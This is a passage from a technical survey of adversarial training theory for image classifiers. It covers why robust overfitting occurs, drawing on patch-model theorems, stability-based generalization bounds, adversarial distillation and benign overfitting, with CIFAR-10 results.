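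A radius so close to the signal strength may not be realistic for CIFAR-10, where δ is about 0.3 times half the measured class separation. If δ were also 0.3 times the signal strength, an attacked example would keep $0.7^3$, or 34%, of its signal score, and the network would continue to learn the signal from it. But the signal may be much weaker than the class separation suggests, because most of the measured distance between images remained when Yang and colleagues randomized the labels.

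### A stronger feature reverses the result

The same two authors, Li and Li, proved the opposite outcome for a similar network trained on different data. Their paper *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) shows that adversarial training drives both robust training error and robust test error towards zero.

In this model, every patch carries information about the label. Each class has a strong, robust feature that appears in few patches and a weak, non-robust feature that appears in most. The attack radius is of the same order as the strength of the non-robust feature and much smaller than that of the robust feature. An attack can therefore erase the non-robust feature but barely affects the robust one.

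Ordinary training still learns mainly the weak, non-robust feature, because a feature's early growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. In the paper's simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows faster early on. The theorem shows that, under ordinary training, clean test error approaches zero and robust test error approaches 100%.

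Adversarial training starts in the same way. The attacks come from a single gradient step, so they are weak at first and strengthen as the network responds more to a feature. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack cancels that feature and the network stops learning it. At the attack radius of 1.2 used in the simulation, the robust feature keeps a strength of 0.8 after the attack, so the network continues to learn it and eventually relies mainly on it. This change came at about epoch 150. Before then, clean test accuracy was perfect and robust test accuracy was zero. Afterwards, robust accuracy began to rise.

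Which result holds depends on the strength $s$ of the label-carrying feature relative to the attack radius δ. When $s$ is much larger than δ, the feature remains clear in attacked examples, and the network can fit them by learning it. When δ is almost as large as $s$, attacked examples contain almost nothing but their own noise. Neither theorem covers intermediate radii, such as half the signal strength.

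The companion paper's simulation is also outside the range that the paper's theorem covers. A radius of 1.2 is more than half of 2, so an attacker could turn the robust feature of either class into an equal mixture of both. No classifier can then have true robust accuracy above 50%. The simulation shows how one feature overtakes the other, but it can't confirm that robust error vanishes.

Li and Li report the same shift on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where adversarial training strengthened the learning of robust features and suppressed the learning of non-robust ones. For CIFAR-10 they used a 34-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10 and a radius of 8/255. In their other paper, attacks on the same architecture still succeeded on about half of the test images, which a theorem predicting vanishing robust test error can't explain.

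### A few unlearnable examples are enough

One way to combine the two results is to let examples differ. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, use nearly the same patch data and cubic network, but with a radius that doesn't erase the signal. Each training example carries one of two robust signals. The network can learn one, but its weights must stay perpendicular to the other, which represents features that a small network lacks the capacity to learn.

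If all training examples contain the learnable signal, adversarial training gives a robust test error of $o(1)$. If a few contain the other signal, robust test error is at least $\frac12-o(1)$, even on new inputs with the learnable signal. The number of these few examples can stay constant as the training set grows.

The learnable examples stop affecting the weights once the network has fitted them, but the unlearnable ones keep producing large gradients until the network has memorized their noise. An attacker can then add the memorized noise pattern to a new input and outweigh its signal. Memorization can therefore destroy robustness even when the signal is far too strong to erase. In Lee and Chung's simulation, for example, the attack radius is 0.5 and the signal strength is 5, so an attack on the signal alone would leave 73% of its score.

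A weakness of the proof is that training attacks change only the signal patch, whereas test attacks can change any patch. The network never trains against the perturbations that make it fail at test time. The theorem also doesn't bound robust training error under the stronger test attacks, so it doesn't establish a robust generalization gap when the same attack is used on training and test data.

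The evidence from images is stronger. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each network at its most robust epoch. Under attack, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images and correctly classified the same 21,899 others. With 34-layer Wide ResNets, the set that every network misclassified shrank to 1,559 images. For ResNet-18, this set also shrank at smaller radii, to 642 images at 4/255 and only 38 at 2/255, which fits Dong and colleagues' observation that robust overfitting disappears at small radii.

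Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of these unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on the full dataset. The network fitted the shuffled labels almost perfectly, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy. The network evidently gains little from the unlearnable images even when their labels are correct.

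The images lost to robust overfitting also match the theory. With PGD training, 10.2% of test images withstood attack at the best checkpoint but not at the end, while 3.3% did the reverse. The final network still labelled more than 95% of the lost images correctly without an attack. But 52.1% of test images failed under attack at both checkpoints. Late memorization therefore explains about 7 points of the final 62% robust test error, most of which was already present at the best checkpoint.

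### Teachers that admit uncertainty

If confident labels on unlearnable images cause memorization, less confident labels should prevent it. One way to test this is adversarial distillation, which trains a network (the student) to match the class probabilities given by an already robust network (the teacher) instead of a single correct label.

Lee and Chung prove that a teacher that is uncertain on the unlearnable examples keeps the student's noise responses at their initial size for longer than memorization would otherwise take. Robust test error then vanishes. A teacher that is confident on those examples has nearly the same effect as ordinary labels. Such a teacher can still be an excellent classifier, since it may be able to use the signal that the student can't represent.

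They compared two teachers on CIFAR-10, each with five distillation methods. The student results below are averages. Entropy measures how uncertain the teacher's predictions are on the unlearnable images.

| | Confident teacher | Undecided teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
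| Student's robust accuracy (PGD) | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| Student's robust generalization gap | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |
| Student's robust overfitting | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The less robust teacher produced the more robust students. Robust overfitting nearly disappeared and the robust generalization gap fell by almost half, with no loss of clean accuracy. The two teachers differ in architecture and training as well as entropy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but Lee and Chung found a strong correlation between entropy and student robustness across a wider set of teachers. The better students' clean accuracy is still about 30 points higher than their robust accuracy.

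### Features that classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose another explanation for the benefit of soft labels. They suggest that adversarial training first learns features that several classes share, and later discards them. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels. Wheels help distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", and training on the label "car" alone penalizes this.

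To measure reliance on shared features, they computed how much each last-layer feature contributes to a class's score on attacked test images and compared these contributions between classes. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their similarity index rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 (36.9% robust accuracy) to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint (47.8%), then fell to 9.0 at the end of training (42.5%). With distillation, neither the index nor robust accuracy fell much after the best checkpoint. The index alone is not a reliable measure of robustness, though, because the final network was more robust than the one at epoch 10 despite having a much lower index.

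Their theory uses a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $w_1$ be the weight on a class's own feature and $w_2$ the weight on the shared ones. For the adversarial loss they use, with a penalty on squared weights, a short calculation gives

$$w_1\propto \mu-2\delta,\qquad w_2\propto\max\Big(0,\ \mu-\tfrac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\delta\Big).$$

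The loss depends only on the closest rival class, so only the weaker of an input's two shared features matters, and its mean is $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Wei and colleagues prove that training therefore drops the shared features once the radius exceeds $(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)/2$. They also show that label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a little probability, raises this threshold.

A further theorem, that shared features always help against an attack and so should not be dropped, holds only for one rival class at a time. With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.4$, the radius is above the threshold of 0.36. Raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the chance of withstanding an attack towards one given rival from 66% to 71%, but it lowers the chance of withstanding attacks towards both rivals, which robust accuracy requires, from 66% to 57%. Dropping the shared features, as training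 does, therefore gives higher robust accuracy in this case.

The model also has no training set, because the loss is an average over the whole distribution. It therefore describes which features a loss function favours when data are unlimited, and it can't produce a robust generalization gap. The measurements on CIFAR-10 don't show whether losing shared features causes robust overfitting or only accompanies it. This account and memorization both predict that soft labels will help, so the success of soft labels isn't evidence for one over the other.

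### Training on fresh examples only

Training on a new example at every step removes memorization but leaves the other effects of the attack, so it is a useful comparison. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives exact learning curves for this setting. The models predict from a single weighted sum of the inputs, as in linear and logistic regression, and the inputs come from one or two Gaussian distributions. As the dimension grows, the random path of the robust test loss approaches a curve given by a system of differential equations.

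Linear regression shows most clearly what the attack does. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $R$ half the mean squared prediction error without an attack. An $\ell_2$ attacker can increase the size of any prediction error by $\delta\|\theta\|$. For Gaussian inputs centred at zero and labels without noise, the loss under attack is

$$R+2\delta\|\theta\|\sqrt{R/\pi}+\tfrac12\delta^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

With $\rho=\|\theta\|/\sqrt{2R}$, the ratio that Sabelli identifies as governing the dynamics, the gradient of this loss is

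$$\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\delta\rho\Big)\nabla R+\Big(\delta^2+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\delta}{\rho}\Big)\theta .$$

The first bracket multiplies the ordinary gradient and acts like a change in the learning rate. The second term pulls the weights towards zero, like the penalty on squared weights in ridge regression. Both effects change during training as $\rho$ changes. If $\rho$ converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem, so the attack changes what the model learns even with unlimited new data.

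Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights move steadily closer to the best robust solution. In ordinary regression without label noise, a small enough constant rate does guarantee this, because every example has zero loss at the solution and no longer changes the weights. In adversarial training, examples still have positive loss at the best robust solution unless its weights are zero, and each new example moves the weights again.

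Adversarial training can therefore be unstable without any memorization. But this instability doesn't explain robust overfitting. Training and test loss can't diverge in Sabelli's equations, because each example is new when the model trains on it and the equations track only the loss on the whole distribution.

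## How the gap grows with training steps

Adversarial training passes over the same examples many times, so the loss on them can diverge from the loss on new examples. Stability theory bounds this gap after a given number of steps in terms of how much the trained network would change if one training example were different.

### Replacing one example

Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples and $S'$ the same set with one example replaced. Write $A(S)$ for the weights that a training algorithm produces from $S$, and $h(\theta; z)$ for the adversarial loss of weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, which is the highest loss within δ of the input. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

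$$\mathbb E_A\big[h(A(S);z) - h(A(S');z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

for every such pair of training sets and every example $z$. The expectation averages over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order of the examples.

The expected robust generalization gap, measured in loss, is then at most ε. To see this, draw a training set $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and one more example $z$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z$ in place of $z_i$. All $n+1$ examples come from the same distribution, so exchanging the names of $z$ and $z_i$ changes no average. The expected training loss on $z_i$ therefore equals $\mathbb E\,h(A(S^{(i)});z)$, and

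$$\mathbb E\big[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}\big] = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb E\big[h(A(S);z) - h(A(S^{(i)});z)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

For ordinary training, Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded ε in 2016. They imagined stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one randomly chosen example at a time, running on $S$ and $S'$ with the same random choices. Their simplest result makes three assumptions about the loss:

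- It is convex in the weights.
- It changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the weights move.
- It is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$.

With a small enough learning rate $\eta$, a step on an example in both sets never moves the two runs' weights further apart. A step on the replaced example adds at most $2\eta L$ to the distance between them, and each step uses that example with probability $1/n$. After $T$ steps the weights differ on average by at most $2\eta LT/n$, so the gap is at most $2\eta L^2T/n$.

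### Why the worst case breaks the proof

This argument works only if two runs with nearly equal weights take nearly equal steps. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, point out that taking the maximum over perturbations can violate this condition even when the clean loss is smooth.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) illustrates the problem with a single weight $\theta$, the input $x = 1$ and the clean loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. The attacker raises $x$ to $1+\delta$ when $\theta$ is positive and lowers it to $1-\delta$ when $\theta$ is negative. At $\theta = 0$, the slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps from $(1-\delta)/2$ to $(1+\delta)/2$. With learning rate $\eta$, two training runs on opposite sides of this jump take steps that differ by $\eta\delta$, however close their weights are.

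In linear regression, the adversarial loss has a kink wherever the prediction for a training example is exactly right, because the attacker can then raise the loss equally by pushing the prediction up or down. Fitting the training data closely therefore brings the weights near these kinks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the loss also has kinks wherever any weight is zero.

For convex losses without smoothness, Xing and colleagues bound the distance between the two runs by a quantity of order

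$$\eta L\sqrt T + \frac{\eta LT}{n}.$$

The first term doesn't shrink with more data. The paper also constructs a smooth clean loss for which adversarial training by full gradient descent, which uses all examples at every step, does separate the weights at this rate. A tiny learning rate would help, since taking $T = n^2$ steps with $\eta = n^{-3/2}$ brings both terms to order $1/\sqrt n$, but for CIFAR-10 this means 50,000 passes through the data.

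One proposal is to add a little Gaussian noise to the weights and inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands near a kink. A regression simulation with 1,000 examples measured how sharply the gradient changed from one step to the next. Noise of size 0.02 mainly removed the rare, extreme jumps, lowering the 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234 but the average only from 179 to 168.

The bound has one obvious defect because its $\sqrt T$ term doesn't contain the radius δ. The term stays the same as δ goes to zero, even though adversarial training then becomes ordinary training.

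### A bound that contains the radius

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, fix this by limiting the size of the jump. Let $L_x$ be the highest rate at which the clean loss's weight gradient changes as the input moves. The worst perturbations for two weight vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both lie within δ of the original input, so they are at most $2\delta$ apart, and

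$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1;z)-\nabla h(\theta_2;z)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2L_x\delta.$$

Xiao and colleagues call this property approximate smoothness. A step on a shared example can now separate the runs, but only by $2\eta L_x\delta$. Adding up the steps gives, for convex losses and $\eta\le1/\beta$,

$$\text{expected robust gap} \;\le\; 2L\Big(L_x\delta+\frac Ln\Big)\eta T.$$

At $\delta = 0$ this is the 2016 bound for ordinary training. As $n$ goes to infinity, the attack term $2LL_x\delta\,\eta T$ remains.

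For example, let $L = 1$, $L_x\delta = 0.015$ and $n = 200$, and let training take 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

| | Attack term | Data term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Twice the steps | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Twice the radius | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Ten times the examples | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| No attack | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If $L_x$ and $L$ were equal, the attack term for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 would be about 1,600 times the data term. Doubling either the number of steps or the radius would then nearly double the bound, and more data would hardly change it.

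Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the distance between the two runs, in which the attack term is of order $\eta L_x\delta\sqrt T$. If the attack term grew at this rate, doubling the steps in the example would raise it to 0.42 instead of 0.60. They conclude that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between $\delta\sqrt T$ and $\delta T$. The lower end of this range doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem bounds the distance between weights for a specially constructed loss, and two distant weight vectors can have the same test loss.

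For a fixed number of training steps, the attack term does not survive unlimited data. Two runs are identical until they use the replaced example, so no kink can separate them before then. An example that training has not yet used also has the same expected loss as a new one. Since $T$ single-example steps use at most $T$ of the $n$ examples, a loss between 0 and $B$ has an expected gap of at most $BT/n$ at any radius, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The attack term can therefore matter only when training makes repeated passes over its data, as it does in practice. Xing and colleagues include a factor of $\min(1, T/n)$ in their lower bound for stochastic gradient descent. Xiao and colleagues leave it out, so their lower bound can't hold when $n$ is much larger than $T$.

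The attack term does not depend on convexity. For bounded non-convex losses and a learning rate of at most $1/(\beta t)$ at step $t$, Xiao and colleagues obtain an attack term of $2LL_x\delta\,T/\beta$. They still assume a smooth clean loss, but ReLU networks have kinks even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues adapt this non-convex bound to compare the training methods in their benchmark. They replace $2L_x\delta$ with $4\beta\delta + 2L$, where $L$ and $\beta$ now describe the network's outputs instead of its loss. This expression is still positive at radius zero, so their bound no longer distinguishes adversarial from ordinary training.

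### Stopping, schedules and averaging

More steps loosen the bound on the gap but reduce the training loss. For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues add the two effects and bound the excess robust test loss, relative to the best possible weights, by

$$2L\Big(L_x\delta+\frac Ln\Big)\eta T+\frac{D^2}{\eta T}+L^2\eta,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The sum is smallest at

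$$T^*=\frac{D}{\eta\sqrt{2L(L_x\delta+L/n)}}.$$

With the starting values in the table and $D = 1$, the best stopping time is 500 steps with an attack and 1,000 without one. This is the theoretical case for early stopping, and it implies that training should stop sooner when the attack radius is larger. $D$ is unknown for real networks, so choosing when to stop still requires held-out data, as in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

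A cyclic learning rate rises linearly from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. With a peak of $2\eta$, it sums to $\eta T$ over $T$ steps, the same as a constant rate of $\eta$, so the bound is the same. The schedule helps only because training with it usually takes fewer steps, which makes it another form of early stopping.

Weight averaging uses the mean of the weights over the whole run instead of the final weights. The bound on the distance between two runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it is half as large for the averaged weights as for the final ones. Averaging therefore halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the training loss unchanged, but it doesn't remove the attack term.

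To match the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with a constant learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used radii from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline looked roughly linear in $T$ at small radii and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large ones, but they don't explain why.

The bound for convex losses fits the usual learning-rate schedule less well. In the other runs, the learning rate was 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The bound is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, and 95% of this sum comes from the first 100 epochs. Yet robust test accuracy began to fall only around epoch 100, when the bound almost stops growing. The patch model of Li and Li, in which the network learns the signal before it memorizes noise, offers an explanation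 for this late start.

### Stability on average over the data

The constants in these bounds are worst cases over all inputs and weights, so they barely reflect the data distribution. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) instead uses on-average stability, which averages the change in loss over random training sets and replacements, whereas uniform stability takes the worst case. The swap argument still works because it needs only this average.

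For convex losses and a single pass through the data, the bound depends on how much the gradients vary between examples and on how much worse the initial weights are than the best ones. Good initial weights, such as those of a pre-trained network, therefore give a smaller bound. But these quantities affect only the part of the bound that is divided by $n$, and the attack term is the same as before.

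The non-convex version of the bound also depends on the curvature of the loss at the initial weights and on the final robust test loss. The paper states that this bound shrinks as a power of $n$ after one pass ($T = n$), but its formula gives that rate only at radius zero. For a fixed positive radius, the powers of $n$ cancel and the bound doesn't shrink.

In experiments with a ResNet-18 on four image datasets, the robust generalization gap grew with the radius and was already large at 2/255. Other experiments kept the radius at 4/255 and changed the data by poisoning, which adds small perturbations designed to make training fail. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning of both the training and test images narrowed the gap and lowered robust test accuracy. The averaged quantities can reflect such a change, unlike constants that cover all possible inputs.

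### Algorithms designed to be stable

If kinks cause the attack term, a method that handles them should remove it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, replace the minimization of the robust training loss $\hat h(w)$ by

$$\min_u\;\min_w\Big[\hat h(w)+\frac p2\|w-u\|^2\Big].$$

The best solutions are unchanged, because $u$ can always equal $w$. For convex losses, the added term makes the inner problem a bowl with curvature of at least $p$. Replacing one example changes its slope by at most $2L/n$ and so moves its lowest point by at most $2L/(np)$, with or without kinks. The outer problem, a function of $u$ known as the Moreau envelope, is smooth. Its gradient step moves $u$ part of the way towards the inner solution:

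$$u\leftarrow u+\eta p\,(w-u).$$

If the inner solution is accurate enough, the gap after $T$ outer steps is at most of order $\eta L^2T/n$, with no attack term.

The result extends to weakly convex losses, which become convex once a large enough quadratic is added. The adversarial loss is weakly convex whenever the clean loss is smooth, because taking a maximum can only create kinks that point downwards, like the bottom of a V. For these losses, the bound with a decreasing learning rate is of order $T^q/n$ for some $q$ below 1.

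Their method stopped the late decline in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

| | Gradient descent | New method | Gradient descent, extra data | New method, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.80% | 51.66% | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The new method adds about 1 point to PGD training and 3 to TRADES, and extra images with guessed labels add 7 to 8. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap comes partly from robust overfitting, which their method removes, and partly from a shortage of data. But without the attack term, the bound has the same order as the one for ordinary training, and robust accuracy is still far below the clean accuracy ordinary training reaches on the same images. The remaining difference would have to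 come from larger constants, which the theory doesn't estimate.

Their method is also hard to distinguish from weight averaging. The update of $u$ is a running average of weights, and as $p$ goes to zero the method becomes weight averaging. Weight averaging has no such guarantee, yet Xiao and colleagues report that it reaches comparable robust accuracy.

They also present a small test with no attack, in which they fit a 10-dimensional centre to Gaussian data using an absolute-value loss. They report that the gap for gradient descent didn't converge to zero as the sample grew to 100,000 points. But any gap left at that size must be tiny, because for every choice of centre, the average loss on that many points is within a few hundredths of its true value, which is at least 8.

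Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove similar results for a non-convex, two-layer neural network with a smooth activation function and a fixed output layer. The results hold for any data distribution. For full gradient descent with exact attacks, the distance between two runs is again of order $\eta\sqrt T + \eta T/n$, and smoothing with the Moreau envelope again removes the first term. The network's width must be at least of order $\eta^2T^2$. For a given width, this limits the number of steps, so Zhang, Wang and Arora interpret the condition as early stopping. Their guarantee applies to the best weights from late in the run, which may not be the final weights.

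### Training across several machines

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the 2022 bound to $K$ machines that each hold $N$ examples. Each machine takes a gradient step on its own data and then averages its weights with its neighbours'. For convex losses, the bound for every machine is

$$2L\Big(L_x\delta+\frac{L}{KN}\Big)\eta T.$$

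Working together enlarges the effective sample to $KN$ but leaves the attack term alone.

In a test with logistic regression on 10 machines, each with 10 examples in 200 dimensions, the gap grew with the radius and the number of training steps. It was smaller when all machines communicated than when they worked alone, a difference that the bound doesn't predict.

The losses here are convex, so the experiment satisfies an assumption that image networks violate. But it doesn't test whether kinks in the loss explain the gap. Under the experiment's $\ell_2$ attack, the adversarial logistic loss has only one kink, where all weights are zero, and training soon moves away from it. The gap's growth with the radius probably has another cause.

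### The clean loss under the same bounds

These bounds include an attack term that distinguishes adversarial from ordinary training, but they apply to the adversarial loss. They bound the clean loss only because it can't exceed the adversarial loss. When the adversarial test loss is high, as on CIFAR-10, the bounds don't explain why clean accuracy is good.

The proof of the 2022 bound also applies to the clean generalization gap. It limits the distance between the weights of two runs, and the clean loss, like the adversarial loss, changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the weights move. Both gaps therefore have the same bound, so it can't explain why one is much larger than the other.

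Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, come closer by separating the attack used in training from the one used in evaluation. They define the expansiveness $q$ of an attack as the largest distance that the perturbed input moves per unit of change in the weights. If two runs end a distance $\Delta$ apart on average, and the loss changes with the input at a rate of at most $L'$, the bounds are

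$$\text{clean gap}\le L\,\Delta,\qquad \text{robust gap}\le (L+qL')\,\Delta .$$

Replacing a training example has an extra effect in adversarial training because the perturbations change along with the weights. The upper bounds on the generalization gap allow the robust gap to be larger than the clean one, but they don't prove that it is.

When $q$ is finite, both bounds shrink like $1/n$ for a fixed number of steps $T$, which Tian and Mao count as an advantage over the earlier results. But the dependence on $T$ is much worse. Without convexity, $\Delta$ contains a sum that more than doubles with every step. After about 15 steps, the sum exceeds 50,000, the number of training examples in CIFAR-10.

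For PGD, $q$ has no finite limit, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse the sign of a gradient entry and move a pixel by a whole step. The robust bound then contains a term that doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. Tian and Mao therefore attribute robust overfitting to the sign function.

They tested this by replacing the sign function in the training attack with tanh, a smooth approximation. Smoother versions gave smaller generalization gaps but were weaker attacks, and networks trained on them could fail against ordinary PGD even on the training images. Some of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from easier attacks rather than better generalization. Xing and colleagues instead recommend more accurate training attacks, because their bound grows with the attack's error. In their regression simulations, less accurate attacks increased both the gap and the robust test loss.

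## When fitting the training data exactly does not harm robustness

The stability bounds get looser with every training step, which suggests stopping before a network fits its training set completely. Yet ordinary networks often fit every training label, wrong ones included, and still classify new inputs well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, define it by three conditions:

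1. The trained classifier fits the noisy training data perfectly.
2. No classifier available to the learner has a test error near zero.
3. The trained classifier's test error is nevertheless close to the lowest possible.

If 10% of all labels are flipped at random, no classifier can have a clean test error below 10%. Overfitting is benign if a classifier memorizes all the flipped training labels and still has a test error of about 10%. The adversarial version applies the same condition to robust error. When this condition is met, a robust generalization gap of about 10 points remains because no classifier can predict the flipped test labels, but the gap between clean and robust test error is close to zero.

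### Why memorized noise can be harmless

The theorems for linear classifiers and two-layer networks use a version of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model with label noise. The classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the length of $\mu$ is the signal strength $s$. The input noise has variance about 1 in each coordinate, and the recorded label is wrong with probability $\nu$, the label noise rate.

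A linear classifier that starts with zero weights becomes the averaging classifier after one step of adversarial training, because an attack can't change the score when the weights are zero. Up to a constant factor, its new weights are $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$. This sum contains about $(1-2\nu)n$ copies of $\mu$ and one copy of each training example's noise. As before, this noise raises the example's own score but adds nothing on average to a new example's score. The increase is about $d$, which can outweigh the signal when the label is wrong.

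Whether the memorized noise does harm on new inputs depends on the signal and the radius. For 100 training examples in 20,000 dimensions, with 10% wrong labels and $\ell_2$ attacks, the averaging classifier has approximately these values:

| | $s=10$, $\delta=1$ | $s=10$, $\delta=5$ | $s=5$, $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked score, mislabelled training example | 10,400 | 3,900 | 16,500 |
| Attacked score, new example with a correct label | 6,400 | −120 | 530 |
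| Standard deviation of the score on a new example | 1,620 | 1,620 | 1,470 |
| Robust training error | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Clean test error | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Robust test error | 10% | 58% | 42% |
| Lowest possible robust test error | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first column, overfitting is benign even under attack. The second column uses the same data and classifier but a larger radius. It shows the same pattern as CIFAR-10, with an almost perfect fit to the attacked training set, the best possible clean error and a high robust test error. A classifier built from $\mu$ itself would have a robust error of only 10% at this radius. The attack succeeds because the memorized noise makes $w$ longer, and an $\ell_2$ attacker can lower any score by $\delta\|w\|$.

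### Linear classifiers after many steps

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that overfitting can stay benign when adversarial training continues. They allow sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's. With $C$ a large constant, their main conditions for $\ell_2$ attacks are:

- The dimension $d$ is at least $Cns^2$ and at least $Cn^2\log n$.
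- The signal satisfies $s^2\ge C\log n$ and $s\ge C\delta$.
- The radius is below a fixed constant and below the margin by which a linear classifier can separate the training data.
- The noise rate is below $1/C$.

With high probability, the robust test error after unlimited training is then at most

$$\nu+\exp\left(-c\left(\frac{s^2-4\delta s}{(c'+\delta)\sqrt d}-\delta\right)^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants. The second term vanishes as $d$ grows if $s$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$. The theorem also covers other $\ell_p$ norms with finite $p$, but above $p=2$ the radius it allows shrinks relative to the signal as the dimension grows.

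The proof follows the weights through training:

1. In such high dimension the examples are nearly orthogonal, so a linear classifier can fit all their labels, including the wrong ones.
2. Gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest robust margin on the training set.
3. Throughout training, the largest loss on any example is at most a constant times the smallest. The few mislabelled examples therefore never dominate the updates.
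4. The weights consequently keep a sizeable component along $\mu$.

For the proof's bound to be informative, the number of steps in Step 2 has to be about $n$ raised to a multiple of $\sqrt d/s$, which can grow faster than any power of $d$.

Chen and colleagues needed only 1,000 training steps in their experiments. They trained on 50 examples with 10% of the labels wrong, using an $\ell_2$ perturbation radius of 0.1 or an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01. When they set $s=d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, robust test error fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension grew. With $s=d^{0.2}$, it fell at first and then rose. Training error reached zero in every case, and two-layer ReLU networks behaved similarly.

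Wang and colleagues question the claim of benign overfitting because Chen and colleagues never show that *robust* training error is small. But this seems to follow from step 2. The radius is below the margin of the training data, so the direction that training approaches classifies every attacked training example correctly.

### Two-layer networks and transformers

Wang and colleagues extend the result to two-layer networks with ReLU or smoother units, trained by full gradient descent on exact $\ell_2$ attacks. The output layer stays fixed. Their conditions on dimension and noise rate are similar, and they also need small initial weights and a learning rate of at most order $1/d^2$. After enough steps, robust training error is zero, and with high probability

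$$R_{\text{clean}}\le\nu+2\exp\left(-c\,\frac{ns^4}{d}\right),\qquad R_{\text{rob}}\le\nu+2\exp\left(-c\left(\frac{s^2}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\delta\right)^2\right).$$

The robust bound holds for $\delta\le (s^2/C)\sqrt{n/d}$, so more examples increase the tolerable radius. But the theorem also requires $d\ge Cns^2$, which keeps this limit well below the signal strength $s$. Wang and colleagues prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% at any radius of $s$ or more, because the attacker can move both clusters to the origin.

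They tested the theorem with a ReLU network of 1,000 units, 100 training examples with 10% of them mislabeled, and an attack radius of one tenth of the signal strength. Robust training accuracy was 100%. In the runs they plotted over time, robust test error settled near the noise rate of 10%, and a weaker signal, a higher dimension or a larger radius increased it. They also varied the signal strength $s$ from 1 to 10 and the dimension $d$ from 1,000 to 18,000. Clean accuracy deteriorated once $d$ exceeded a multiple of $s^4$, and robust accuracy once $d$ exceeded a multiple of $s^2$. When the signal is strong, there is therefore a range of dimensions in which the network fits all attacked training examples and classifies clean inputs well but fails under attack.

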